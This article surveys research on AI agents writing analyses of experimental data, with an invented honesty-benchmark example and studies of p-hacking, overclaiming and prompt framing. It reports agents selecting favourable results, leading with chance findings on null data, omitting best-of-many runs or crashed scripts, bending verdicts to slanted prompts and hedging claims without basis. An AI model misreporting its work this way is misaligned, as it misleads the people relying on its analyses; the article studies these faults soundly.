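# Catching vacuous and misleading findings in AI-written analyses of experimental data

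## What makes a finding vacuous or misleading

People increasingly use large language models to read experimental data and write up the findings. A user gives the model a results table, a dashboard or a folder of experiment logs and asks what it shows. Often the model works as an agent that writes and runs code, reads the output, decides what to do next, and finally writes a report. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used such agents.

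A finding is any sentence in a write-up about what the data show. A finding is vacuous if it is true but tells the reader nothing, because it is trivial or because it could not have come out any other way. It can also mislead, usually by claiming more than its numbers can support. Both faults can occur when the arithmetic is correct, and neither is obvious on reading. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a system that reads large collections of traces (a trace is the full record of what an agent did) and reports patterns in them. In one test, a model checked each finding against some of the traces behind it, and the researchers removed the unsupported findings. Two other models then judged the reports before and after, and preferred the version with the unsupported findings in 13 of 16 rounds. They seem to have rewarded the number of findings, and a busy human reader could easily do the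 same.

### An invented experiment and its summary

Suppose a developer wants its language model to answer more honestly. Its researchers train four variants of the model, A to D, each by a different method, and compare them with the unchanged baseline on ten honesty benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and each of these has 200 questions. A grading model gives every answer an honesty grade from 0 to 10. An answer counts as honest at 5 or above, and the score on a benchmark is the share of answers that count as honest. A script also attaches a "deceptive" flag to any answer with a grade below 3. Four variants on ten benchmarks make 40 comparisons with the baseline. An agent reads the results and returns this summary:

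> Honesty scores vary considerably across the ten benchmarks. Answers flagged as deceptive received much lower honesty grades than other answers (1.4 against 7.2 on average). Variant C is significantly more honest than the baseline, scoring 71% against 61% on benchmark 7 (p = 0.03). Variant A is also more honest than the baseline, at 66% against 62% on benchmark 3. Variant D reaches 74% on benchmark 5.

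Every number here really is in the files, and all five sentences are faulty.

It is trivial to report that a model's scores vary across benchmarks. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so any model will score differently on them, and equal scores would be surprising. *Taxi* (2026), which describes a system of agents that investigate other agents' logs on a schedule, offers a workable test: ranking findings by how much they would surprise a competent reviewer, and treating overall tallies as background unless the rate itself is surprising.

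The sentence about flagged answers is tautological. The script computes the flag from the grade, so flagged answers must have lower grades, even if the grading model assigned grades at random.

Variant C's ten-point gain is a product of post hoc selection, which means choosing what to test or report after seeing the results. The agent looked at 40 differences and reported only the largest in its summary, without mentioning the other 39. The largest of 40 differences tends to look impressive even when no training method had any effect.

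Variant A gave 132 honest answers to 200 questions (66%), compared with 124 (62%). A difference of eight answers is too small to support the unqualified claim that variant A "is more honest". This is an unsupported finding, meaning one stated more strongly than the size of the effect and the noise in the data allow.

The 74% for variant D comes from the wrong run, a run being one complete execution of an experiment. Variant D scored 74% in a pilot that gave the model different instructions, but 67% in the experiment that the summary describes. The error is in the number's provenance, the link from a reported figure to the run, metric and file that produced it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misattributed numbers, which exist but belong to a different experiment, metric or run, from fabricated ones, which never existed. Misattribution was much more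 common than fabrication in the agent-written papers examined in the study.

### Effect sizes, noise and p-values

The effect size is how big the difference is, which for variant A on benchmark 3 is 4 percentage points. That figure is only an estimate, because a different 200 questions would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests thinking of a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a vast pool of questions the test-writers might have used. The standard error measures how far the score typically moves from one such draw to the next, and halving it takes four times as many questions. A model's answers to the same question also vary from run to run. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

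A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range, usually about two standard errors either side of the estimate. If analysts compute 95% intervals over and over, in settings where the assumptions hold, about 95% of those intervals will contain the true value. When the interval for a difference includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference at all. (They are compatible with many other differences too, so this does not show that the effect is absent.)

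Miller compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real benchmarks. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a coding test and by 2.7 on a multilingual test of grade-school mathematics, while Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a harder mathematics test. Reporting that Dreadnought won two out of three would be correct but misleading, because the confidence intervals for both of its leads include zero. A reader choosing a model would probably still pick Dreadnought based on that report. Only Galleon's lead, the smallest of the three, has an interval that excludes zero (1.2 to 3.8 points). The harder mathematics test has 5,000 questions, compared with 164 in the coding test.

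The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if there were no effect and the analyst had fixed the analysis in advance. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or less. Null data are datasets shuffled or simulated so that they contain no effect. An analysis's false-positive rate is the share of null datasets on which it still reports an effect. For a sound test with the usual threshold, that rate is about 5%.

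People often misread these quantities, including people who teach them. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found misunderstandings in every group. A common one is to read the p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true. For example, variant C's p = 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the training did nothing.

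A small p-value does not mean a large effect. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, points out that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) told an AI agent to search a US health survey for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed. The agent found that each additional 10 nanomoles per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower on a scale from 0 to 27 (p = 0.0006). It would be true to report that "vitamin D is significantly associated with lower depression", but most readers would take that to mean a sizeable difference, which the data do not support.

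For AI-written analyses, the most important condition in the definition is that the analyst fixed the analysis in advance. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value depends on every assumption behind its calculation, including that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. A p-value may be small because there is an effect, or because someone picked it out for being small. Variant C's p-value of 0.03 would be correct if the analyst had planned to compare only variant C with the baseline, and only on benchmark 7, but the analyst had no such plan. The 0.03 also doesn't support a claim as broad as "a significant gain in honesty", because it covers only one comparison on one benchmark.

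### Forking paths and p-hacking

Researchers were producing misleading findings of this kind long before agents could. In the best-known demonstration, *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn set out to find statistically significant evidence for something impossible. They had students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece and then asked for their dates of birth. The students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, with p = 0.040.

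The students, the data and the test were all real, but the short version of the write-up omitted how much flexibility the researchers had allowed themselves in collecting and analyzing the data. They ran 34 students but reported on only 20, dropping a third group that heard a children's song. They checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. They also asked about a dozen questions and used one of the answers, the father's age, as a statistical control. Without that control, the difference was smaller and p was 0.33.

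Simmons and his co-authors also simulated four such liberties on data with no effect: choosing between two outcome measures, adding participants after a first look, controlling for gender or not, and dropping one of three conditions. Each one alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to between 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together raised it to 61%. The team later gave the name "p-hacking" to running many analyses on the same data and reporting only the significant ones. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to it and thought it "wrong the way it is wrong to jaywalk".

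*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that the problem with p-hacking can arise even when a researcher runs only one test. Write y for the data, φ for the analyst's choices (which cases to drop, which groups to compare) and T(y; φ) for the resulting test. If the analyst settles φ before seeing y, the p-value means what it should. A p-hacker computes T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on, and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken thought researchers mostly compute T(y; φ(y)), a single test with choices that depend on how the data happened to look. These researchers can truthfully say they ran only one test, but their p-value is still misleading because it depends on what would have happened with other data, and with other data they would have run a different test.

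One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study in which women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. The researchers had a theory and tested it, and Gelman and Loken accept that they were not fishing. But a difference in pink alone or red alone would also have suited the theory. The study compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while a similar paper in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Gelman and Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths, after Borges. Each choice looks natural once the data are in, but many of the possible analyses lead to p < 0.05.

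The agent in the invented experiment need not have computed 40 p-values. It could have looked down the table, noticed variant C on benchmark 7, and run one test. If variant B had stood out on benchmark 2, it would have tested that instead. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that an agent invalidates the p-value by inspecting the data before settling on the analysis, even if it never deliberately searches for a favourable result.

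Exploring the data is still legitimate. Gelman and Loken write that the most important hypotheses in their own applied work could never have been formulated ahead of time. Simmons and colleagues ask only that researchers report exploratory work as exploratory, or follow it with an exact repetition of the design and analysis that "worked". Preregistration, which means recording the analysis plan before collecting the data, also leaves researchers free to explore, and it lets readers tell the planned analyses from the others. The claim about variant C would be a good finding if it were stated honestly, for example: "Of 40 comparisons with the baseline, the largest difference was variant C's ten-point gain on benchmark 7. We had not planned to single this one out, and it needs a fresh test."

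A large, significant result can still fail a test on fresh data. Gelman and Loken describe a team of psychologists who found such a relationship between political attitudes and perceptual judgement. Before publishing, the team repeated the experiment on a big new sample, with the analysis fixed beforehand. Based on their first result, they had estimated a more than 99% chance that the repeat would be significant, but it gave p = 0.59.

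### What changes when an agent does the analysis

Each additional analysis path takes a human analyst hours of work, which used to limit how many were tried. An agent can try many paths quickly and cheaply. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an agent took about 15 minutes and $1.68 to fit about 100 versions of an analysis and choose one to report. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same health survey and told the second to find no correlation between vitamin D and depression. It found none (p = 0.855), even though both agents were required to stick to choices that an epidemiologist could defend.

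Agents also go wrong when the request isn't slanted. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) examines cases in which agents gave a strong "yes" on null data. In the vast majority, the agent had either misunderstood statistical significance, with some taking a high p-value for strong evidence, or tried several models and chosen the most significant one. Gunsilius and colleagues asked four agents for a compelling finding in data without any effects, and the agents got a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, depending on the agent.

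Readers can question a human analyst about a report, but they see less of the work behind an agent's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues observe that an agent's report often goes to people who never see the code, logs or intermediate files. They cite a case study in which agents carried out many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed this in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of what they were doing. Reading the report more closely would not have helped much, because the evidence against such a result is in what the agent left out. Fa and Culjak call this the "negative space" around a claim, meaning the analyses that would have counted against it but that nobody ran or published.

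Agents make one part of the reviewer's job easier. People rarely write down the models they fitted and abandoned, so reviewers of human work mostly have to guess at the forking paths. An agent's trace can record the analyses it discarded and its stated reasons for discarding them. Miao and colleagues conclude that agents make the garden of forking paths both easier to search and easier to audit. But a reviewer can only audit it if somebody keeps the trace and passes it on with the report. A reviewer who opened the trace behind the invented summary would find the other 39 comparisons in a minute or two.

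## How often AI-written analyses claim too much

Published rates of overclaiming range from 6% to 98%. They depend on the model, the request it received, what the researchers counted as a fault and who judged the analyses, so a rate means little without those details.

### Data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues have the cleanest measurement, because they simulated the data and so knew the right answer. They generated 100 datasets, each representing a randomized trial of an invented employment-support programme with 2,000 people, half of whom joined it. Each dataset recorded nine outcomes per person, including employment, earnings, debt and psychological distress, at 6 and 12 months. The equations that generated the outcomes did not include the programme, so its true effect on every outcome was zero.

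Each of four agents then analysed every dataset once. The researchers told each agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study", and invited it to compare outcomes, follow-up dates and groups of participants. They also asked it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. A codebook fixed the type of regression, but the agent chose the outcome, follow-up date, participants and control variables.

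| Agent | Usable reports | Reports that led with a significant effect | Share of those whose opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Both, as a share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 99 | 97 (98%) | 85% | 83% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100 | 88 (88%) | 70% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 74 (74%) | 31% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 52 (54%) | 35% | 19% |

The statistical tests were sound. In a companion experiment, the researchers took analyses that GPT-6-Luna had chosen and reran them on new data with no effects. Only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, close to the expected 5%. The excess came from choosing among many comparisons. Nine outcomes at two dates make 18 comparisons, even without subgroups. In the reports that led with a significant result, GPT-6-Luna typically mentioned about 90 tests and the other three agents more than 300. With so many chances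 of a false positive, the rates mostly measure how willing each agent was to lead with one.

A report that leads with a chance result does not mislead readers if it immediately says the result may be chance. The researchers therefore had a model read the first 800 characters of each report, with the statistics masked, and note whether they gave any concrete reason to doubt the finding. Calling the finding exploratory did not count. The two Claude agents often warned that the finding failed a correction or was consistent with chance, Sonnet in 65% of its significant leads and Opus in 54%. GPT-6.1-Sol did so in 18% and GPT-6-Luna in 1%. The last column of the table multiplies the rate of significant leads by the share without a warning, which is probably the better estimate of how often a busy reader would come away with a false belief. It also separates the agents more sharply. Sonnet and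 GPT-6.1-Sol differ by 14 points on significant leads and by almost 40 on leads without a warning.

Simulated data might have made the agents behave unusually, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the test on data from three published studies: a workplace wellness programme, an information video for working mothers and a survey of consumers. In the first two they shuffled the records of who had received the treatment, and in the third they added a made-up treatment. GPT-6-Luna, the only agent they tested this way, reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets.

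GPT-6-Luna also analysed 99 datasets in which the programme really did raise employment, by 6.2 percentage points. It reported a significant effect in all 99, but it also did so in 98% of the datasets with no effect. A reader therefore learns almost nothing about whether the programme works from being told only that GPT-6-Luna "found a significant effect". In 12 of the 99 datasets, the agent led with an outcome that the programme had not changed rather than with the real effect.

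All these rates come from a request for something compelling, and other wordings give other rates.

### Requests from working scientists

Most people who use an agent have a question of their own, and their data usually contain some real effects. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 178 opening messages that users had sent to K-Dense Web, a commercial AI agent for science. The models received the messages word for word, with any attached files, and ran without K-Dense's own software. All the authors work for K-Dense, which sells an improved version of such models and so may have an interest in showing that the bare ones fall short.

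Each of the nine models ran each request once, for a total of 1,602 runs. Three models, two of them also among the nine, judged every run. Each judge read the final answer and a summary of what the agent had done, opened some of the output files, and could attach any of 16 failure tags. "Overclaiming" was the most common tag, appearing in 31.4% of the 4,806 assessments (one per judge per run).

The judges often disagreed. Overclaiming tags came from at least one judge in 54.4% of runs, at least two in 26.9%, and all three in 12.9%. About half of the tagged runs had a tag from only one judge. No human scored the runs, so there is no way to tell whether in those cases the judge caught a real problem or was too strict.

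The models differed even more than the judges did. GPT-5.6-Sol was tagged in 6.4% of the assessments of its work and its smaller sibling GPT-5.6-Luna in 9.7%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash was tagged in 68.2%. Claude Opus 5 was tagged in 32.6% despite coming second on overall quality, so overclaiming was not simply a symptom of weak models. GPT-5.6-Sol's figure may be too low because it was also one of the judges. Brueckner and colleagues found that it scored its own work 0.83 points too high on a ten-point scale, after allowing for its strictness towards others and for the quality of the work, and it may have been equally lenient with the tags. Even if it never tagged itself, the other two judges must have tagged it in only 9.6% of their assessments on average, which is still low for this group.

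K-Bench defines overclaiming as a final answer that overstates the "quality, completeness, or certainty of what was done", which includes describing an unfinished job as finished as well as reporting unsupported findings. The judges had a separate tag for bad statistics, including wrong tests, p-hacking and mishandled multiple comparisons. They used it on 6.6% of assessments, and 92% of those also had the overclaiming tag. Only about a fifth of the overclaiming assessments had the statistics tag, so most of the overclaiming that the judges saw did not involve statistics they recognized as faulty.

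Requests with attached files had a higher rate than those without (33.9% against 25.4%). This suggests that the risk for work on a user's own data is somewhat higher than the overall figure, although many of the attachments were text documents. All nine models also scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy, so a reader who judges write-ups by how well they read will overrate all of the models.

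### One clinical analysis, stage by stage

An overall rate does not show where in an analysis problems start. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital followed one agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, through each stage of a clinical study. They used public data on 7,802 eyes treated for a form of macular degeneration, an eye disease that destroys central vision. An earlier published paper had analysed the same data and released its code, so the researchers had a reference for every step.

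The researchers ran the agent 27 times. In nine runs, it only had to propose research questions. In another nine, it received the study's aims, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it carried out a plan the researchers had written.

The early stages went well. Two graders scored the 18 proposed questions at 4.2 out of 5 for importance but only 3.0 for novelty. All nine of the agent's plans named the right statistical methods.

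The code was less reliable. One run failed completely, and the other 17 agreed closely on the simplest results, the median times until a patient's sight reached or fell below a given level. But when the agent worked from its own plan in two of the three versions of the software, all six runs dropped the same 184 eyes from one group, because the code used a strict inequality where the reference did not. The six runs shared this mistake, so their agreement did not confirm the result. The agent also wrote code that departed from the plan it was given. The researchers had written in their plan that the number of injections should be left out of the statistical model and explained why, but the agent included it in run after run.

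The agent then copied its results into text with very few errors. The researchers compared the summaries line by line with the logs and found that the numbers matched in nearly all runs. One summary reported figures from a corrected rerun without mentioning that the original script had crashed.

The last stage was a narrative interpretation of the results. Of 17 narratives, a clinician found eight fully satisfactory and seven with minor issues. The other two had clinically important errors. In one, the agent wrote that one drug was better at restoring good vision, but the published analysis had found no such difference. In the other, it reported that patients who started with better sight kept good vision for a shorter time. A mistake in the code had reversed this result, so a reviewer who checked the narrative against the log would have found that they agreed. The agent called the result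 paradoxical and confidently explained it.

Two in 17 is 12%, but with so few narratives the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 36%. The study also covers only one model and one dataset, which had already been cleaned. The researchers later found that the published statistical model they used as the reference violated one of its own assumptions and ignored the grouping of eyes by patient. The agent had repeated both weaknesses without testing for them, so some of the "correct" runs were correct only in that they matched the paper.

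### Summaries of finished research

Many readers see only a summary of a write-up, often written by another model. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the original scientific texts. An example from the invented experiment would be turning "variant C scored higher than the baseline on benchmark 7" into "variant C's training makes language models more honest".

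Three of the ten models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. Most of the ten overgeneralized even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and the newer models tended to be worse than the older ones.

These models are old now, and the percentages may not hold for newer ones. Gunsilius and colleagues cite research in which most findings about language models disappeared or shrank within 15 months of publication. The problem still matters because it can occur even when the analysis is correct. A model that condenses a careful report for a manager can leave out the limits the report placed on its claims, and the manager can't tell from the short version that they are missing.

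### Underconfidence and needless hedging

Models do not always claim too much. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested how models weigh evidence when they must state a probability. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, gives the model a biological hypothesis, for example that a particular drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. The model then sees up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that a direct test supports the hypothesis.

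Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol would assign the higher probability to the supported one about three times in four, but their probabilities were too low overall. The Brier score is the average of (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the hypothesis was supported and 0 if not, so lower is better. Neither model scored significantly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

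Some of this underconfidence may come from the design of EDB-Bio, in which exactly half of the hypotheses are true. A model that assigns low probabilities to most proposed drug effects will look too pessimistic there, even if those probabilities would suit ordinary research. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration.

The same models also overreacted to individual results. Igoe and colleagues measured how much each result changed a model's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), that a hypothesis was true, and compared these changes with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. A slope of 1 between the two means that the changes were the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means that they were too large. For example, if a result moves a model from 50% (even odds) to 80% (4 to 1), a slope of 0.5 means that the evidence justified only half that change in log-odds,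 to 67% (2 to 1). The slopes ranged from 0.13, for a small open model that answered without reasoning, to 0.89, for a model that the team had trained on the task. The two frontier models had slopes between these, both reliably below 1.

A model may be too sceptical overall and still overreact when it sees a striking result. For an AI-written analysis, the overreaction is probably the greater danger, since a write-up tends to be organized around its most striking result. A model that is cautious when it states probabilities may also be less cautious in prose. Nobody asks an agent for a probability when it writes up a dashboard, and it can lead with a finding that it would rate at 40% if asked.

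Some models also hedge too much. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers older than ChatGPT so that they would hold up under peer review. A model then counted the qualifications that had no basis in the material the writer had received. In paragraphs that analysed results, the original paragraphs had 0.04 of these per 100 words, Claude Opus 5.5's versions had 0.08, and GPT-6-Astra's had 1.30. GPT-6-Astra also retracted 7.9% of the original claims outright, while no other model retracted more than 1%.

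In a second task, the models wrote paragraphs from a sheet that listed a paper's methods and results but not the authors' interpretation. This is closer to what an agent does with a results table. The differences were smaller, but GPT-6-Astra still added the most unfounded qualifications, with at least one in every discussion paragraph.

Some of the caution was justified. Two PhD students read the full papers and checked rewrites whose prompt had mentioned a reviewer's likely concerns. They agreed that GPT-6-Astra had retracted a claim in 18 cases, and judged 13 of these retractions warranted and one unnecessary (they disagreed about the rest). The added qualifications were justified less often. Of 60 from three models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong. In one rewrite, GPT-6-Astra, which had seen only one paragraph of the paper, withdrew a claim that one set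 of summaries simplified its source papers more than another, although readability scores elsewhere in the paper confirmed it.

A reviewer cannot use the amount of hedging as a sign of care. A caveat is useful if it names a real limit of the evidence, such as "on one of ten benchmarks". If a model hedges a finding until no result could contradict it, the finding is vacuous. Other models may not distinguish useful caveats from empty ones. When Liao and colleagues had the qualifications cut from the rewrites, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. Four human readers found GPT-6-Astra's hedged rewrites harder to read than versions it had only polished.

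### Why the rates differ

| Study | What the researchers counted | Standard of comparison | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunsilius and colleagues | Reports that led with a significant effect | Known truth (no effects) | 54% to 98% |
| Brueckner and colleagues | Assessments with an overclaiming tag | Opinion of three judge models | 31.4% |
| *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* | Narratives with clinically meaningful errors | Published analysis and a clinician's opinion | 2 of 17 |
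| Peters and Chin-Yee | Summaries broader than the original text | The original text | 26% to 73% (three models) |

Much of the spread comes from the data. When nothing in a dataset has an effect, every claimed effect is false, so an agent's tendency to report something produces errors. On ordinary data, the same tendency would often lead it to a real effect. The chance that a significant finding from GPT-6-Luna is false also depends on how many real effects there are to find, so the 98% does not measure that chance.

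The rate of overclaiming also depends on whether a study counts whole reports or individual findings. A judge in K-Bench could tag a whole run because of one bad sentence, so longer answers had more chances to fail. If a report contains ten findings and each independently has a 3.7% chance of being overclaimed, the chance that at least one is overclaimed is about 31%, which is K-Bench's overall rate. None of the four studies gives the share of individual findings that are faulty, which would be the most useful number for a reviewer checking a report sentence by sentence.

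The rate can also vary from one task to another for the same model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported a significant effect as its main finding on 74% of the datasets without effects. When the same researchers gave it real data on minimum wages and employment and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding", it declined to choose a finding on that basis in 97% of runs.

The best guide to a particular write-up is probably the study whose request most resembles the one that produced it. If the user asked the AI to find something interesting in a large table, the request is close to the test by Gunsilius and colleagues, and the reader should expect selected findings. If the user specified the analysis in advance, the AI had less to select from, and the main worry is errors like those in the eye study: a wrong boundary, an extra variable, or a confident explanation of a bug.

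### Faults without a rate

The rates for post hoc selection are the most reliable, because any effect reported in data without effects is known to be false. Rates of unsupported findings vary widely with the judge and the definition. The evidence on provenance is mixed. The agent in the eye study copied its numbers almost perfectly, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found many misattributed numbers in papers written by agents. One likely reason is that each run in the eye study had only one analysis to report, whereas a paper draws on many runs with similar-looking results.

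There is almost no data on how often AI-written analyses report trivial or tautological findings. None of K-Bench's 16 tags covers statements that are correct but uninformative. The nearest tag, "shallow analysis", was applied to 17.7% of assessments, but it means superficial treatment of a task that demanded depth, and even an in-depth analysis can include a trivial finding, such as that scores vary across benchmarks. The clinician in the eye study assessed interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the published paper, and a narrative could pass on all three and still contain empty sentences. The closest thing to a count is the 36 of 60 qualifications that gave a careful reader no new information, but qualifications are not findings, and most of the 60 came from one model.

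This gap exists because researchers usually detect errors by comparing a statement with a known truth, a log or a source text, and a vacuous statement passes these comparisons because it is true. To count vacuous findings, somebody has to decide what the intended reader already knew, or work out from the definitions that the result could not have been different. Researchers have not yet done this on a large scale, and a low overclaiming rate does not show that a model avoids vacuous findings. A model could match GPT-5.6-Sol's 6.4% and still fill its reports with sentences like the one about answers flagged as deceptive.

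## How the wording of the request changes the finding

A reviewer should read the request that produced a write-up before checking any of its numbers. This takes a minute, and it can explain findings that the data can't. Fa and Culjak told two agents to look for opposite results on vitamin D and depression in the same survey, and each agent found what it had been told to find. Most slanted requests are milder. A user mentions which result would be welcome, asks for "the best evidence", or questions whether an awkward data point belongs. A reader who receives only the report can't see how the request was worded.

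### Refusing one wording and accepting another

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues at Stanford tested the effect of wording in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (2026). They gave two coding agents the data from four published political science studies that had found no effect or almost none. They ran 640 sessions with eight prompts, which combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure for a significant result.

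*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that both agents' estimates were stable under plain requests and when the user asked outright for a significant result. The agents refused to provide such a result because it would be scientific misconduct. But when the researchers presented the search through alternative analyses as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents complied and searched systematically. How much they inflated the results depended on how many choices the study's design left open.

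So an agent's refusal in one session is weak evidence about what it will do in the next. The agents seem to have reacted to how the request sounded more than to what it would have them do. A reviewer who scans the prompt for phrases like "make it significant" could miss the same problem. It is better to ask what the agent had to do to satisfy the request, and in particular whether it had to try many versions of the analysis and report one end of the range. (Trying many versions is fine if the report gives the whole range.)

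Newer models are no more predictable. Gunsilius and colleagues found that their agents selected results in one setting but declined to in another, and they conclude that an agent's own caution gives no statistical guarantee.

### The estimate and the verdict

A slanted request can also change the conclusion while barely changing the numbers. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) found this using data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed. The question was whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each carried out the whole study, from research design to written conclusion, 20 times under each prompt.

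Every run produced estimates and a verdict. The estimates are the statistical models' figures, each with a confidence interval, for how much support changes with immigration. A single run usually had many estimates because the agent tried several measures and models. The verdict is the run's answer to the question, which the researchers coded as "support" or "lack of support" for the hypothesis. A decision rule should connect the estimates to the verdict. For example, one of Claude Code's rules was to declare the hypothesis supported if at least four of six estimates were negative with p below 0.05.

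The neutral prompt only set the task. A second prompt told the agents to explore other defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

| Agent and prompt | Average share of a run's estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis | Runs with a verdict of "support" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, slanted | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
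| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, slanted | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Under the slanted prompt, only 26.0% of Claude Code's estimates supported the hypothesis, up from 18.7%, but 90% of its runs concluded in favour of it. The rise in supporting estimates was within the noise, although 20 runs are too few to rule out a modest real shift. Someone who checked only the estimates would have thought the instruction had almost no effect.

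Alizadeh and colleagues traced the change to the decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained a rule and 10 of its conclusions quoted one. Under the slanted prompt, those numbers fell to 8 and 2. The researchers found only three cases in which the agent openly loosened a rule. In one, it noticed that 16 of 18 effects were in the right direction and then adopted a rule that counted this as support.

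Plans without rules can't be the whole explanation, though. A rule in the plan protects the reader only if the agent applies it in the conclusion, and the researchers' counts imply that at least six of the eight slanted runs whose plans had a rule still ended in "support", compared with none of the 11 neutral runs with one.

Codex mostly resisted the instruction, though the share of its estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the prompt did not steer Codex's choice of analyses. But a search for supportive results would also produce fewer contrary ones, so I would leave the question open.

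People's conclusions don't always match their estimates either. Among the 73 human teams, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. Telling the agents that they held anti-immigration views barely changed their estimates or verdicts, a much smaller effect than an instruction had.

### Do more accurate models bend more easily?

In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) argue that better models often go along with slanted requests. They simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. After the merger, prices gradually rose by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in the emergency room, and the merger had no effect in three other departments. Once prices had fully risen, the true average effect across the six departments was about 4.2%. An analysis that pooled all departments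 and months, including the early months before the full rise, would correctly give about 2%.

Fourteen models analysed the data under three prompts, usually 30 times each. The neutral prompt began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". The other two began "I want to show that", followed by either the claim that hospitals raised prices or the claim that they did not. When the user wanted to show no increase, the estimates from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 fell sharply towards zero. These four were among the most accurate models under the neutral prompt, and Allen and Peterson conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to framing.

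The fall in the estimates is a real problem, because the data contained a real effect. The trade-off is much less certain, because the two scores behind it are not independent. Allen and Peterson score accuracy by how close a model's neutral estimates come to the truth. They score compliance, for each department, as

compliance = (N − P) / N

where N is the model's average estimate under the neutral prompt and P its average under the prompt that asks for no increase. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A model with low compliance counts as having high integrity. Since N appears in both scores, a model can look steadfast merely because its neutral estimates were wrong. Three invented models show how, for an effect that is really 4%:

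| Invented model | Neutral estimate (N) | Estimate when asked to show no increase (P) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4% | 1% | 0.75 |
| Estimates far too high | 20% | 17% | 0.15 |
| Never finds anything | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The first two models both moved by three points, but the accurate one scores as five times more compliant. The third gets a perfect integrity score because it was already as low as it could go.

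The three departments with no effect make the problem worse, because an accurate model's N is close to zero there. A drop from 0.2% to 0.1% then counts as much as a drop from 8% to 4% in cardiology. The models' integrity scores lie between roughly −1 and 0.2, so the division doesn't seem to have produced absurd values, but trivial changes could still have had a large effect on the scores.

Allen and Peterson also recorded any conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. If a model estimated a 1.5% rise under both prompts but called it "no effect" under one of them, the recorded estimate would fall from 1.5% to zero even though only the conclusion had changed. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the models changed their analyses or, like Claude Code in the immigration study, mainly their conclusions.

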